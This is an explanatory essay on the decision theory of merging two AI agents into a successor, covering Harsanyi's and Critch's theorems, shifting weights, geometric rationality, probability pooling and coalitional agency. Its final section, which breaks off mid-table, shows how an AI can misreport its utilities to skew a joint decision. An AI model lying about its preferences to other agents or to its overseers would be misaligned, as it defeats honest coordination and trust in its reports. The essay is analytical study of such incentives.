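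Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when it is shared equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that this rule gives priority to people who are worse off, so it is not utilitarian. They add that Harsanyi's theorem still links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. A person with this utility function would refuse to gamble their well-being on double or nothing, and a group that adds up such utilities prefers equality for the same mathematical reason.

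Greaves replies that the objection is mostly about words, because it assumes that "well-being" already referred to one precise quantity before decision theory existed. She thinks the term was somewhat indeterminate, and that Harsanyi offered a reasonable way to make it precise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this indeterminacy with an analogy from her work. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by checking which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume.

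The sum can also count one party's interests more than once. Suppose a selfish party cares only about its own pleasure, while an altruistic party cares equally about its own and the selfish party's. If we add their utilities with equal weights, the selfish party's pleasure counts three times as much as the altruist's.

Two AIs can merge without settling any of this. The paperclip AI only has to prefer the successor to its other options, which doesn't require it to have well-being. The objection matters more if someone claims that a successor does the most good because it maximizes a sum.

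### Whether advanced AIs maximize expected utility

Both theorems assume that the parties are expected utility maximizers. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that we should expect this of advanced AIs. An agent that violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Developers and competition will favour AIs that avoid such losses, so advanced AIs should satisfy the axioms.

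One weakness of the argument is its reliance on the continuity axiom. Philosophers have constructed trades that exploit agents who violate the other three axioms, but they have no such argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. This does not guarantee a loss, though it may seem unwise. Such an AI may have no ordinary utility function to put into a weighted sum.

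It is also unclear how much an AI would gain from satisfying all the axioms. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can lead them to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An inconsistency does harm only if another agent notices it and can exploit it. Removing every inconsistency takes computing power that the AI could use for something else. A more plausible claim is that competition will push AIs towards maximizing expected utility, especially where others are likely to exploit them.

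The other party may learn very little from knowing that an AI behaves like an expected utility maximizer. Suppose an AI pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, three pennies poorer, but its behaviour still fits a utility function that assigns a higher value to a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Any behaviour fits some utility function of this kind. To merge, the parties need utility functions that also predict what each AI would want in situations it has not yet faced.

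An AI with inconsistent preferences may also have a reason not to merge. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences has to give up at least one of these three preferences. For example, a successor that ranks A above C would trade C for A, although the original AI would rather have kept C.

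## Weights that shift as predictions succeed or fail

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. In 2017 Critch showed that when they disagree, the successor's policy can be Pareto optimal only if each party's weight rises or falls with the accuracy of its predictions. Critch and Russell developed the result further, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows it. Groups that might share an AI are likely to disagree about probabilities. For example, MIRI, where Critch then worked, noted in *New paper*, its announcement of the result, that developers have a wide range of beliefs about how hard it is to align AI with anyone's values.

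### A bet on the colour of a cake

In one example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will see a cake and then divide it between them. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, though neither cares about the colour. Each assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole one.

| Robot's rule | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
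| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

The last rule is a bet on the colour. Each party thinks it has a 0.9 probability of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3.

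Critch and Russell also consider ties between policies. If r is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice would then never get more than half the cake, so she could expect 20 at most. Bob is in the same position if r is exactly 2/3, so no fixed weights give both of them an expected 27.

The bet appeals to Alice and Bob only because they disagree strongly. If each were 60% confident, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, and both would rather split the cake. Whatever the colour turns out to be, the bet also yields a total utility of only 30, compared with 40 for an even split. Mongin and other economists have questioned whether a group should act on this kind of agreement.

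### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers a successor that acts for a finite number of steps, remembers everything it has observed and done, and can choose between plans at random before it starts. The parties must agree on which actions it can take and what it might observe, but they can disagree about how the world works.

Suppose the successor has taken actions a and made observations o. If its policy is Pareto optimal, there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, such that its next action always maximizes

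w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[u₁] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[u₂]

Here P₁(o | a) is the probability that party 1's prior gave to those observations, given those actions. E₁[u₁] is the utility party 1 would expect from the next action if it knew everything the successor has seen and done so far. The terms for party 2 are defined the same way. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule with two positive weights is Pareto optimal. The rule extends to any number of parties.

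The proof begins with the same Pareto frontier argument as Armstrong's theorem. Because the successor can choose between plans at random, every Pareto optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂], where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each party's own prior. The weights are fixed, but they apply to complete policies, evaluated before the successor has observed anything. The next step is to derive what such a policy does after an observation.

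The weighted sum in the previous paragraph equals the successor's expected score in an imaginary problem that starts with the toss of a hidden coin, which lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as party 1 believes and the successor's score is u₁. If it lands tails, the world works as party 2 believes and the score is u₂. A policy that is best for this problem therefore also maximizes the weighted sum.

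The successor never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how it landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now

P(heads | o, a) = w₁P₁(o | a) / [w₁P₁(o | a) + w₂P₂(o | a)]

The expected score of an action is the probability of heads times E₁[u₁], plus the probability of tails times E₂[u₂]. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which doesn't depend on the next action. Dropping it leaves the formula in the theorem.

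In the cake example with equal starting weights, seeing a red cake raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores for giving it all to Alice and all to Bob swap. The robot carries out the bet for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. If Alice and Bob were only 60% confident, a red cake would raise Alice's weight only from 0.5 to 0.6, and the robot would still split the cake.

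Critch calls the coin a fiction. Taken literally, it would mean that Alice's goals are the right ones if the world works as she believes, and Bob's are right otherwise. But he suggests that if a person unknowingly balanced several moral outlooks this way, shifting towards one of them might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

### How the parties' beliefs enter the decision

The successor judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs. Suppose the paperclip AI expects a new alloy to make machines last longer, while the staple AI expects it to crack. Until the successor has evidence about the alloy, it would use the alloy in the paperclip machines and ordinary steel in the staple machines, although one of these choices must be a mistake. A successor with one averaged set of beliefs, like the one in Dai's example of the safe, would normally use the same material for both.

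The successor also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what happened. Only the ratio between the parties' probabilities matters, so an observation that both considered equally likely leaves their relative weights unchanged. A party that gave an observation a probability of zero permanently loses all its weight if that observation occurs.

If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they don't affect which action scores highest. E₁ and E₂ are also equal, so we can write both as E. The successor then maximizes E[w₁u₁ + w₂u₂] with weights that never change, which is Harsanyi's form.

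### How far the weights can drift

Even a mild disagreement can shift the weights a lot if it comes up repeatedly. Suppose the successor receives a series of signals, each either 0 or 1. One party gives each signal a 0.6 probability of being 1, whatever the earlier signals were, and the other gives it 0.4. The parties start with equal weights. Each 1 multiplies the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each 0 divides it by 1.5.

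| Ones | Zeros | Ratio of weights | First party's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.06 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0 | 57.7 | 0.98 |

Suppose the first party is the paperclip AI, the second is the staple AI, and the successor chooses among the three original options after ten signals. The successor makes only paperclips if the paperclip AI's weight is above 0.7, which takes at least seven ones. It makes only staples if there are at least seven zeros, and otherwise it chooses the compromise. The paperclip AI believes it has a 38.2% chance of getting all paperclips and a 56.3% chance of getting the compromise, so its expected utility is 0.382 × 10 + 0.563 × 7 ≈ 7.8. The staple AI expects the same, because its beliefs are the mirror image. Both prefer this to a guaranteed compromise, which is worth 7, even if the signals have nothing to do with paperclips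 or staples.

A party can also gain nearly all the weight by luck. If the signals are really fair coin tosses, both parties are equally wrong, yet after 100 signals there is about a 37% chance that one of them has a weight of at least 0.98.

### The experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simulated environment in which an agent moves across a grid one square at a time to reach a goal. They modified it to have two kinds of goal. Party 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

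The researchers computed the agent's policy with point-based value iteration, a planning method that finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs. They sampled 331 beliefs. The agent's belief is the probability that it is in party 1's world, and this probability is also party 1's weight.

They then ran the policy in a world where every move succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. By the ninth frame, after eight successful moves in a row, it turned down towards goal 1. Party 2 had given each success a probability of 0.8, and 0.8⁸ is about 0.17, so the eight moves had increased the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's about sixfold.

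In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing party still expected as each run went on. At every point along the route, they simulated the agent 100 times in a world that worked as the loser believed. In the world without slips, party 2 still expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. Its earlier optimism makes sense because it still expected slips, and a single slip would have given it all the weight. In the slippery world, party 1 could see after one move that it had lost.

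The experiment shows that a planning algorithm can produce the behaviour the theorem describes. It covers one small environment in which the experimenters specified both parties' beliefs and goals. The parties could not leave the arrangement, so the experiment can't show whether a real party that lost out would accept the result.

### Whether the loser keeps the deal

At the start, Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an even split, but a party that loses such a bet may then want to break the agreement. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI can still go to war, and each expects 4 from fighting. If the signals go against the paperclip AI and the successor starts making only staples, the paperclip AI expects 0 from the deal and would rather fight.

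Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help parties agree on contracts, provided they remain willing to uphold the contracts after the bets are settled. A complete merger would remove the need for this condition because the losing party would have given up the means to fight, which is also why the die roll was binding in Dai's example of two countries. But the parties to a real agreement usually continue to exist and keep some control over the system they have built. The theorem doesn't model this continued control, and Critch and Russell leave it to future work.

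A party that loses out and can't leave may still have been treated unfairly. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said he didn't intend the theorem as a recommendation. He worried that someone might run the formula on behalf of people who were all excited about it at first, and that those with mistaken beliefs would end up much worse off. He studied Pareto optimal policies because they make cooperation more likely. If a plan wastes something that one party could have had, that party may choose its best alternative instead, even though it would have accepted a better plan. He saw a trade-off between encouraging cooperation and being fair, and had no settled view on how to balance them.

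Filan replied that some stable institutions already reward people for knowing more. In the stock market, for example, someone who knows more about a company's future has an advantage when trading its shares. Critch answered that the market gives more and more resources to those who are best at predicting it, and he cited the Occupy Wall Street protests as a revolt against this. Filan noted that people who know little about individual companies can protect themselves by buying an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. The parties to a merge could protect themselves similarly by agreeing to fixed weights, though they would give up the gains from betting.

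### Disagreements that the parties have not settled

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is demanding, because each party must also know that the other knows this, and so on. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and have this kind of shared knowledge of each other's opinions on a question must have the same opinion. Under the theorem's assumptions, a lasting disagreement therefore has to come from different priors.

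Critch told Filan that it is very unrealistic to assume that people share a prior, because they have different genes and grow up in different cultures. He also doubted that people who disagree usually know exactly what they disagree about. Two people might argue about whether losing privacy to AI systems would cause distress, and not notice that they mean different things by "distress". In his experience, talking for longer always uncovers some confusion or some difference in information. If so, his theorem rarely describes two people at the start of a negotiation, and two AIs would fit it better only if they could inspect each other's beliefs.

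The assumption matters because a disagreement may simply reflect that one party has seen less than the other. Suppose Bob has secretly looked at the cake and knows it is green. If he tells Alice, they agree about the colour, and an even split gives him 20. If he keeps quiet and Alice accepts the bet, he gets 30 and she gets nothing. If Alice suspects that he has looked, she should treat his eagerness to bet as evidence that the cake is green and refuse.

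Critch suggests that the parties could trade information for weight. Alice might accept a lower weight if Bob told her what he had seen, because the information would help her choose a better policy for the successor. One could model this by writing each party's beliefs as a function of the other's and looking for a pair that no longer changes. There may be several such pairs, and the theorem gives no way to choose between them.

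Real agents also change their minds by thinking, without seeing anything new. An ideal Bayesian agent never needs to do this, because it has already worked out everything that follows from its prior. Critch told Filan that no physical agent can do this much computation, and that his own framework does not handle the problem well. If a party makes bad predictions because it had not finished a calculation when the successor was built, the formula lowers its weight just as it would if the party's considered opinion had been wrong.

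### Updateless agents

Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, has suggested that agents would escape Critch's result if they followed it. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy is best as judged by its prior beliefs. Such an agent doesn't reconsider its policy in light of what it later observes.

For an updateless Alice, the 90% can express how much she cares about what happens if the cake is red. Her utility function is then 0.9 times the value of what she gets if the cake is red, plus 0.1 times the value of what she gets if it is green. Bob's utility function has these multipliers reversed. If the robot gives each utility function a weight of 0.5, the bet scores 27 and an even split scores 20, so the robot chooses the bet without changing the weights.

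The robot behaves exactly as it would under Critch's formula, and Critch's own proof starts from fixed weights on complete policies. Updateless decision theory therefore avoids the shifting weights only by describing the same policy differently.

Being updateless makes more difference to whether the loser keeps the deal. After seeing a green cake, an ordinary Alice expects nothing from the bet and would like to cancel it. An updateless Alice still judges her policy by her original 90% chance of winning. If Bob would have refused to bet with someone who planned to cheat, she honours the bet, because keeping her word is worth 27 to her and planning to cheat is worth 20, from an even split. She has no such reason to honour it if Bob had no way of knowing whether she would cheat.

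### Parties with different time preferences

The weights may also have to change when the parties agree about every probability but differ in patience. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studies parties that receive a reward at each step and value later rewards less. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values a reward one step later at 0.9 times the same reward now. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action.

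Suppose one party wants the successor to play and another wants it to work. The first party gets a reward of 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The second party gets a reward of 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the possible plans have the following values.

| Plan | Value to the play party | Value to the work party | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
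| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the successor still has equal weights tomorrow, it faces the same choice and puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest value in the table.

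Pitis proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that the parties and the successor satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and that none of them changes its mind about a plan merely because time has passed. It also assumes that the successor respects Pareto Indifference and that every party's preferences affect the successor's. If the parties' discount factors can differ, no successor with Markovian rewards can meet all these conditions. Fixed weights on the parties' own rewards therefore work only if the parties discount the future at the same rate.

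The solution is to multiply each party's weight by its discount factor at every step, which requires the successor to store only one extra number per party. After one day, the play party's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and the work party's from 1 to 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for one more day first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the successor keeps to its plan. After ten days, the play party has less than 0.3% of the total weight.

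This shift resembles the one in Critch's theorem in that the successor carries out a plan that had the highest weighted sum at the start. However, discounting shifts the weights on a timetable that both parties can calculate in advance, and always toward the more patient party. The shift from differing beliefs depends on what the successor observes, and each party expects to gain from it.

Pitis assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and objects that the scheme of Desai and colleagues leads to worse results for the group when the successor knows more than the parties do. Pitis would prefer to try to bring the parties' beliefs together.

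A successor that never departs from its original plan also lets the first day's preferences control the whole future, even if the parties later want something else. One remedy Pitis proposes is to reset the weights every N steps. Another, called historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. Both give up a little consistency, but the first day's decision-maker may lose very little. In the work and play example, one day of play followed by 30 days of work is already worth about 3.09 by the first day's standards, whatever the successor does afterwards, while always working is worth 3.00.

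## Building fairness into the merged agent

Two parties can reject a weighted sum even if they agree on every probability. Dai described such a case in September 2008, two months after he proposed merging. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if, for example, they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each.

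Suppose a successor would have a 0.9 chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, or a 0.8 chance of reaching the staple goal. With equal weights, trying for paperclips scores 0.45 and trying for staples scores 0.40, so the successor always tries for paperclips. The staple AI can work this out in advance, so it refuses to merge.

Different weights don't solve the problem. If the paperclip AI's weight is w, the two goals score 0.9w and 0.8(1 − w), which are equal when w is 8/17. Above 8/17 the successor serves only the paperclip AI, and below it only the staple AI. At exactly 8/17, the successor is indifferent between the two goals and any lottery over them. If the parties want to share the chances, they have to toss a coin before they build the successor, or program it to toss one if there is a tie. A fair coin gives the paperclip AI a 0.45 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.40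 chance. But a small change in either probability can break the tie. If the successor learns that its chance of reaching the paperclip goal is 0.901 rather than 0.9, it will pursue only that goal.

Dai thought each AI should agree only if it had close to a 50% chance of success. This makes sense if the AIs are evenly matched and war would ruin both, but in general the terms depend on the disagreement point. If each AI has a 0.3 chance of reaching its goal by fighting, both gain from any coin that selects paperclips with probability between 1/3 and 5/8.

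In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an example with the same structure. Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and each one's utility is proportional to the amount they get, unlike in Critch and Russell's example, where the second half of the cake was worth less than the first. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and the slightest incentive can decide who gets the whole cake. If a few crumbs would fall off on the way to Bob, Alice gets everything. Alice and Bob can split the cake evenly without flipping a coin, whereas in Dai's example an even split leaves both AIs with nothing.

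### Why a maximizer cannot prefer the coin

To share the chances reliably, the successor would have to prefer the coin toss to both possible results. The independence axiom rules this out. Suppose the successor ranks paperclips at least as high as staples. If we mix a 50% chance of paperclips into each option, the first is still paperclips for certain, and the second becomes the coin toss. By independence, the ranking stays the same, so the successor can't prefer the coin toss to paperclips.

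An expected utility maximizer can like gambling enough to prefer an even chance of $0 or $2 to a certain $1, but not to a certain $2. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory. He took this as a sign that the theory, which economists developed for individuals, doesn't suit agents that represent groups.

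Economists had already debated this problem. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) considered a society that must give a benefit to one of two people and doesn't mind which. If the society maximizes expected utility, it is also indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing the first person. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. He accepted the independence axiom for individuals but not for society, which may care about how it makes a choice as well as about the result. He therefore rejects Harsanyi's assumption that society maximizes expected utility, but he can still accept that it should respect unanimous preferences.

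A common reply is that the outcomes have been described too coarsely. Suppose a parent has one car to give to two children and prefers to toss a coin. We can treat "the first child gets the car after a fair toss" and "the first child gets the car without a toss" as different outcomes. The parent can then prefer the outcome with the toss without violating independence. The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this strategy could make any pattern of choices consistent with the axiom.

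The reply also runs into difficulty with the two AIs, because the paperclip AI cares only about paperclips and the staple AI only about staples. Neither cares whether a universe of staples came about through a fair toss so, by Pareto Indifference, the successor can't care either. Fairness can enter a weighted sum only if at least one of the parties already values it.

### Multiplying expected utilities

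Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, accepts that a fair group will violate independence. In what he calls geometric rationality, the group maximizes a weighted geometric mean of its members' expected utilities instead of a weighted sum. For two parties, this is

(E[u₁])^a · (E[u₂])^(1 − a)

The exponent a is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the first party counts. The parties also have to agree on a zero for each utility function, and neither utility may fall below its zero. If the zeros are at the disagreement point and the exponents are equal, the result is the Nash bargaining solution.

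The formula first averages each party's utility over the lottery and then multiplies the averages. If we instead multiplied the utilities for each outcome and then averaged, every option in Dai's example would score zero, because each outcome leaves one AI with nothing. Averaging first also makes the rule satisfy Pareto Indifference, because two lotteries that give every party the same expected utility have the same geometric mean.

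Suppose the successor in Dai's example tries for paperclips with probability p. The formula becomes (0.9p)^a · (0.8(1 − p))^(1 − a), which is highest when p equals a. The successor therefore pursues the first party's goal with probability equal to that party's exponent. With equal exponents, it tosses a fair coin to choose between the goals, even if the 0.9 turns out to be 0.901. In Ngo's example, each person's share of the cake equals their exponent.

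The geometric mean still selects a point on the frontier, so by Armstrong's theorem that point also maximizes some weighted sum, possibly in a tie. To find the weights, we divide each party's exponent by its expected utility and rescale the results to add up to 1. Lower expected utility gives a party a larger weight because the same small gain is a larger proportion of what it has. For the fair coin, 0.5/0.45 and 0.5/0.40 rescale to 8/17 and 9/17, the weights that produced the tie.

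As with the Nash bargaining solution, the matching weights change when the options do. Suppose the successor's chance of reaching the staple goal falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A successor with equal exponents still tosses a fair coin to choose a goal, so the staple AI keeps a 0.20 chance of success. With fixed weights of 8/17 and 9/17, paperclips score 0.42 and staples 0.21, so the successor never tries for staples. Ngo's main concern is this kind of case. Parties can't foresee every situation their successor will face, and a weighted sum doesn't separately protect either party if circumstances become unfavorable to it.

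### Keeping to a fair bargain

Garrabrant illustrates his view with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob more strongly prefers Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. The following utilities fit these preferences.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
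| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 20 | 40 |

If the couple maximize the product of their expected utilities and California is not an option, they choose Boston. When they plan for the possible job offer, they choose California if it comes and Atlanta if it doesn't. This plan gives Alice an expected utility of 2.2 and Bob 16.2, for a product of 35.6. With Boston as the fallback, they would get 2 and 17, for a product of 34. Bob already benefits greatly from the chance of California, so it is fairer for Alice to get her preferred city if the offer doesn't come. But the couple prefer Atlanta to Boston as part of a lottery and Boston to Atlanta on its own, which violates the independence axiom.

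This seems to let a bookie exploit them. They start with Boston as their fallback and pay a penny to change it to Atlanta. The job offer then falls through. If they reconsider from scratch, they pay another penny to switch back to Boston and end up with their original fallback and two pennies less. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse the second trade. They are updateless, so they still count the good fortune Bob would have had in California and keep to the plan they would have agreed on in advance.

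*On The Independence Axiom* defends this answer using a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. He showed that independence holds if an agent making decisions in stages carries out its own plans and, at each stage, considers only what can still happen. Decision theorists call the second assumption consequentialism. The essay argues that an agent who always carries out its plans can't be exploited, so it can give up consequentialism and independence without losing money. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this approach resolute choice.

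The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected, citing Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, which argues that rationality requires independence. When the time comes to act, a resolute agent may prefer to abandon its plan. If it carries out the plan anyway, it either acts against its preferences or changes them to match the plan, in which case it is no longer defending the ones it started with. The essayist replied that an agent's preference can be about the whole plan from the start and so never change. Another commenter found it odd to reject exploitable preferences because they lose money while accepting a rule that can pass up a better option that is still available.

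This reply is more convincing for a successor than for a married couple. Once the offer has fallen through, Bob still wants to live in Boston and has to be persuaded to move to Atlanta. A successor contains no separate agent like Bob unless its designers include one, so it can simply prefer the whole plan.

One of Garrabrant's readers suggested that Alice and Bob could do better by agreeing to move to Boston if the offer fell through, with Bob paying Alice more than enough to make up for the move. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize a sum if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, but his example assumes they can't. Two AIs could often compensate each other with matter and energy. This wouldn't work in Dai's example, because an AI gains nothing from resources that leave it below 60%.

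### The defence of the weighted sum

A reader of Dai's example proposed that both AIs give up their power, toss a coin they both trust, and then build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility function. Whoever wins, the new AI is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. By the frontier argument, such lotteries can reach every point on the frontier, so fairness doesn't require a successor that violates independence. But the two AIs must bind themselves to the result before the toss, because the loser will want to back out.

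The AIs may not need a coin if they merge before learning whose goal will be easier. In Dai's example, they already know that paperclips will be easier. Suppose instead that one goal will turn out to have a 0.9 chance of success and the other 0.8, and each AI is equally likely to have the easier one. A successor with equal weights waits to learn which goal is easier and then pursues it, so each AI's goal has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of success. With a fair coin, the chance would be only 0.425. In the discussion of Ngo's post, one commenter argued that agents with linear utilities would be happy with a deal like this, since losing everything in half of all cases is fine if they gain enough in the other half.

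This example also shows a risk of the geometric mean. If the successor applies it only after learning which goal is easier, it tosses a fair coin and each AI expects 0.425, which is worse for both. To avoid this, the successor has to apply the rule to complete plans before learning anything, then keep to the plan it chooses. Some weighted sum also ranks that plan first or tied for first, so Garrabrant's rule matters in practice mainly in situations the parties' plans don't cover.

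The post *Total utilitarianism is fine* argues that examples like Ngo's are persuasive because they ignore that most people get less from each extra slice of cake than from the one before. Suppose Alice and Bob each have utility equal to the square root of their own share of the cake. The frontier is then a curve instead of a straight line, and each point on it maximizes a different weighted sum. With equal weights, each gets half the cake. If Alice's weight rises to 0.6, she gets 69%. No lottery is needed, and a small change in the weights or in the cost of serving Bob changes the shares only slightly.

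According to the post, anyone who thinks an equal split is better for agents with linear utilities has misdescribed what those agents want. An agent with linear utility values half a cake the same as a 50% chance of a whole one, so it has no reason to prefer an equal split to a coin flip for the whole cake. If a group prefers equality more strongly than its members prefer to avoid risk, it is adding a preference that doesn't come from its members.

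A similar disagreement arose over the main example in *On The Independence Axiom*, an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of their wealth. One commenter pointed out that when gains compound, an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth makes the same choices, and this agent satisfies independence. The author replied that the two agents would choose differently when gains add up instead of compounding. At least some behaviour that looks like a violation of independence may therefore come from a curved utility function.

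The defence works best for goods that the parties can divide. In Dai's example, each utility function jumps from 0 to 1 at the 60% mark, so maximizing a weighted sum can't produce a compromise. The staple AI also has reason to reject a successor that will never make staples if it has a better alternative, even if it doesn't value equality. The post's claim that only weighted sums satisfy Pareto Indifference assumes that the group values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. Garrabrant rejects that assumption, and his rule satisfies Pareto Indifference without it.

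### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), use a geometric mean in a different way. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent acts by sampling from this distribution, and the probability it assigns to an outcome shows how much it favours that outcome. In their main results, its utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). They compare two ways of combining agents, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1:

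- Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the agents' probabilities, P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o).
- Logarithmic pooling takes their weighted geometric mean, P(o) ∝ Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ, and rescales it so that the probabilities add up to 1.

An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. For example, suppose the paperclip AI assigns 8% to all paperclips, 2% to all staples and 90% to a compromise, while the staple AI assigns 2%, 8% and 90% to the same outcomes. The results below use equal weights and natural logarithms.

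| Distribution | Paperclips | Staples | Compromise | Paperclip AI's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 8% | 2% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% | −0.360 |

The staple AI's figures are the same by symmetry. Both AIs gain from logarithmic pooling, because it shifts probability toward the outcome they both favour, and both lose from linear pooling.

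Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. They compare it to choosing a dictator at random, with each agent's chance equal to its weight. The result follows from their formula for an agent's gain,

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the pool is from the agent's own distribution and is never negative. A linear pool is at least as spread out as its members are on average. The weighted average of the members' gains therefore can't be positive.

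Logarithmic pooling can benefit every agent, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability of each outcome lies between the probabilities the two agents assign to it. If the agents favour different outcomes, each loses some probability on its favourite. If they favour the same outcome, the agent that favours it more strongly loses some probability on it.

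This doesn't mean that two AIs with only paperclips and staples to choose between should fight, because the paper compares the pool with what an agent would get if its own distribution decided everything, which is usually much better than the disagreement point. The gains in the table also depend on the AIs sampling from their distributions. If the paperclip AI could choose its favourite outcome, it would pick the compromise and get −0.105, more than it gets from either pool.

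Since each agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, logarithmic pooling adds up the agents' utilities with fixed weights, as Harsanyi's form does. It then chooses an outcome at random, with higher sums more likely, instead of always choosing the highest. An outcome that only one agent favours therefore still has some chance.

The method also works for agents made of smaller agents. If we replace a member with subagents whose logarithmic pool reproduces it, and divide its weight among them accordingly, the overall distribution stays the same. But Lee and colleagues prove that a member can gain from joining while one of its subagents loses. If an earlier merge had produced the paperclip AI, a deal that benefited it could still harm one of the agents that merged to form it.

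## The case for staying separate

Every merge considered so far depends on the parties' real utility functions, and a party may have good reasons to hide its own. In 2025 Ngo proposed an alternative he calls coalitional agency. The agents stay separate and make joint decisions by an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each agent does best by being honest and following the rules. He thinks a single mind may also be a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. He describes the theory as vague and tentative.

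### Why a weighted sum rewards lying

Ngo argues that the only general way to find out another agent's utilities is to ask, and that the agent can lie. To see what a lie can gain, suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI have two more options than before. They agree to rate every option from 0 to 10 and to build a successor that picks the option with the highest total.

| Option | Paperclip AI's true utility | Its false report | Staple AI's true utility | Its false report |
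|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly paperclips | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
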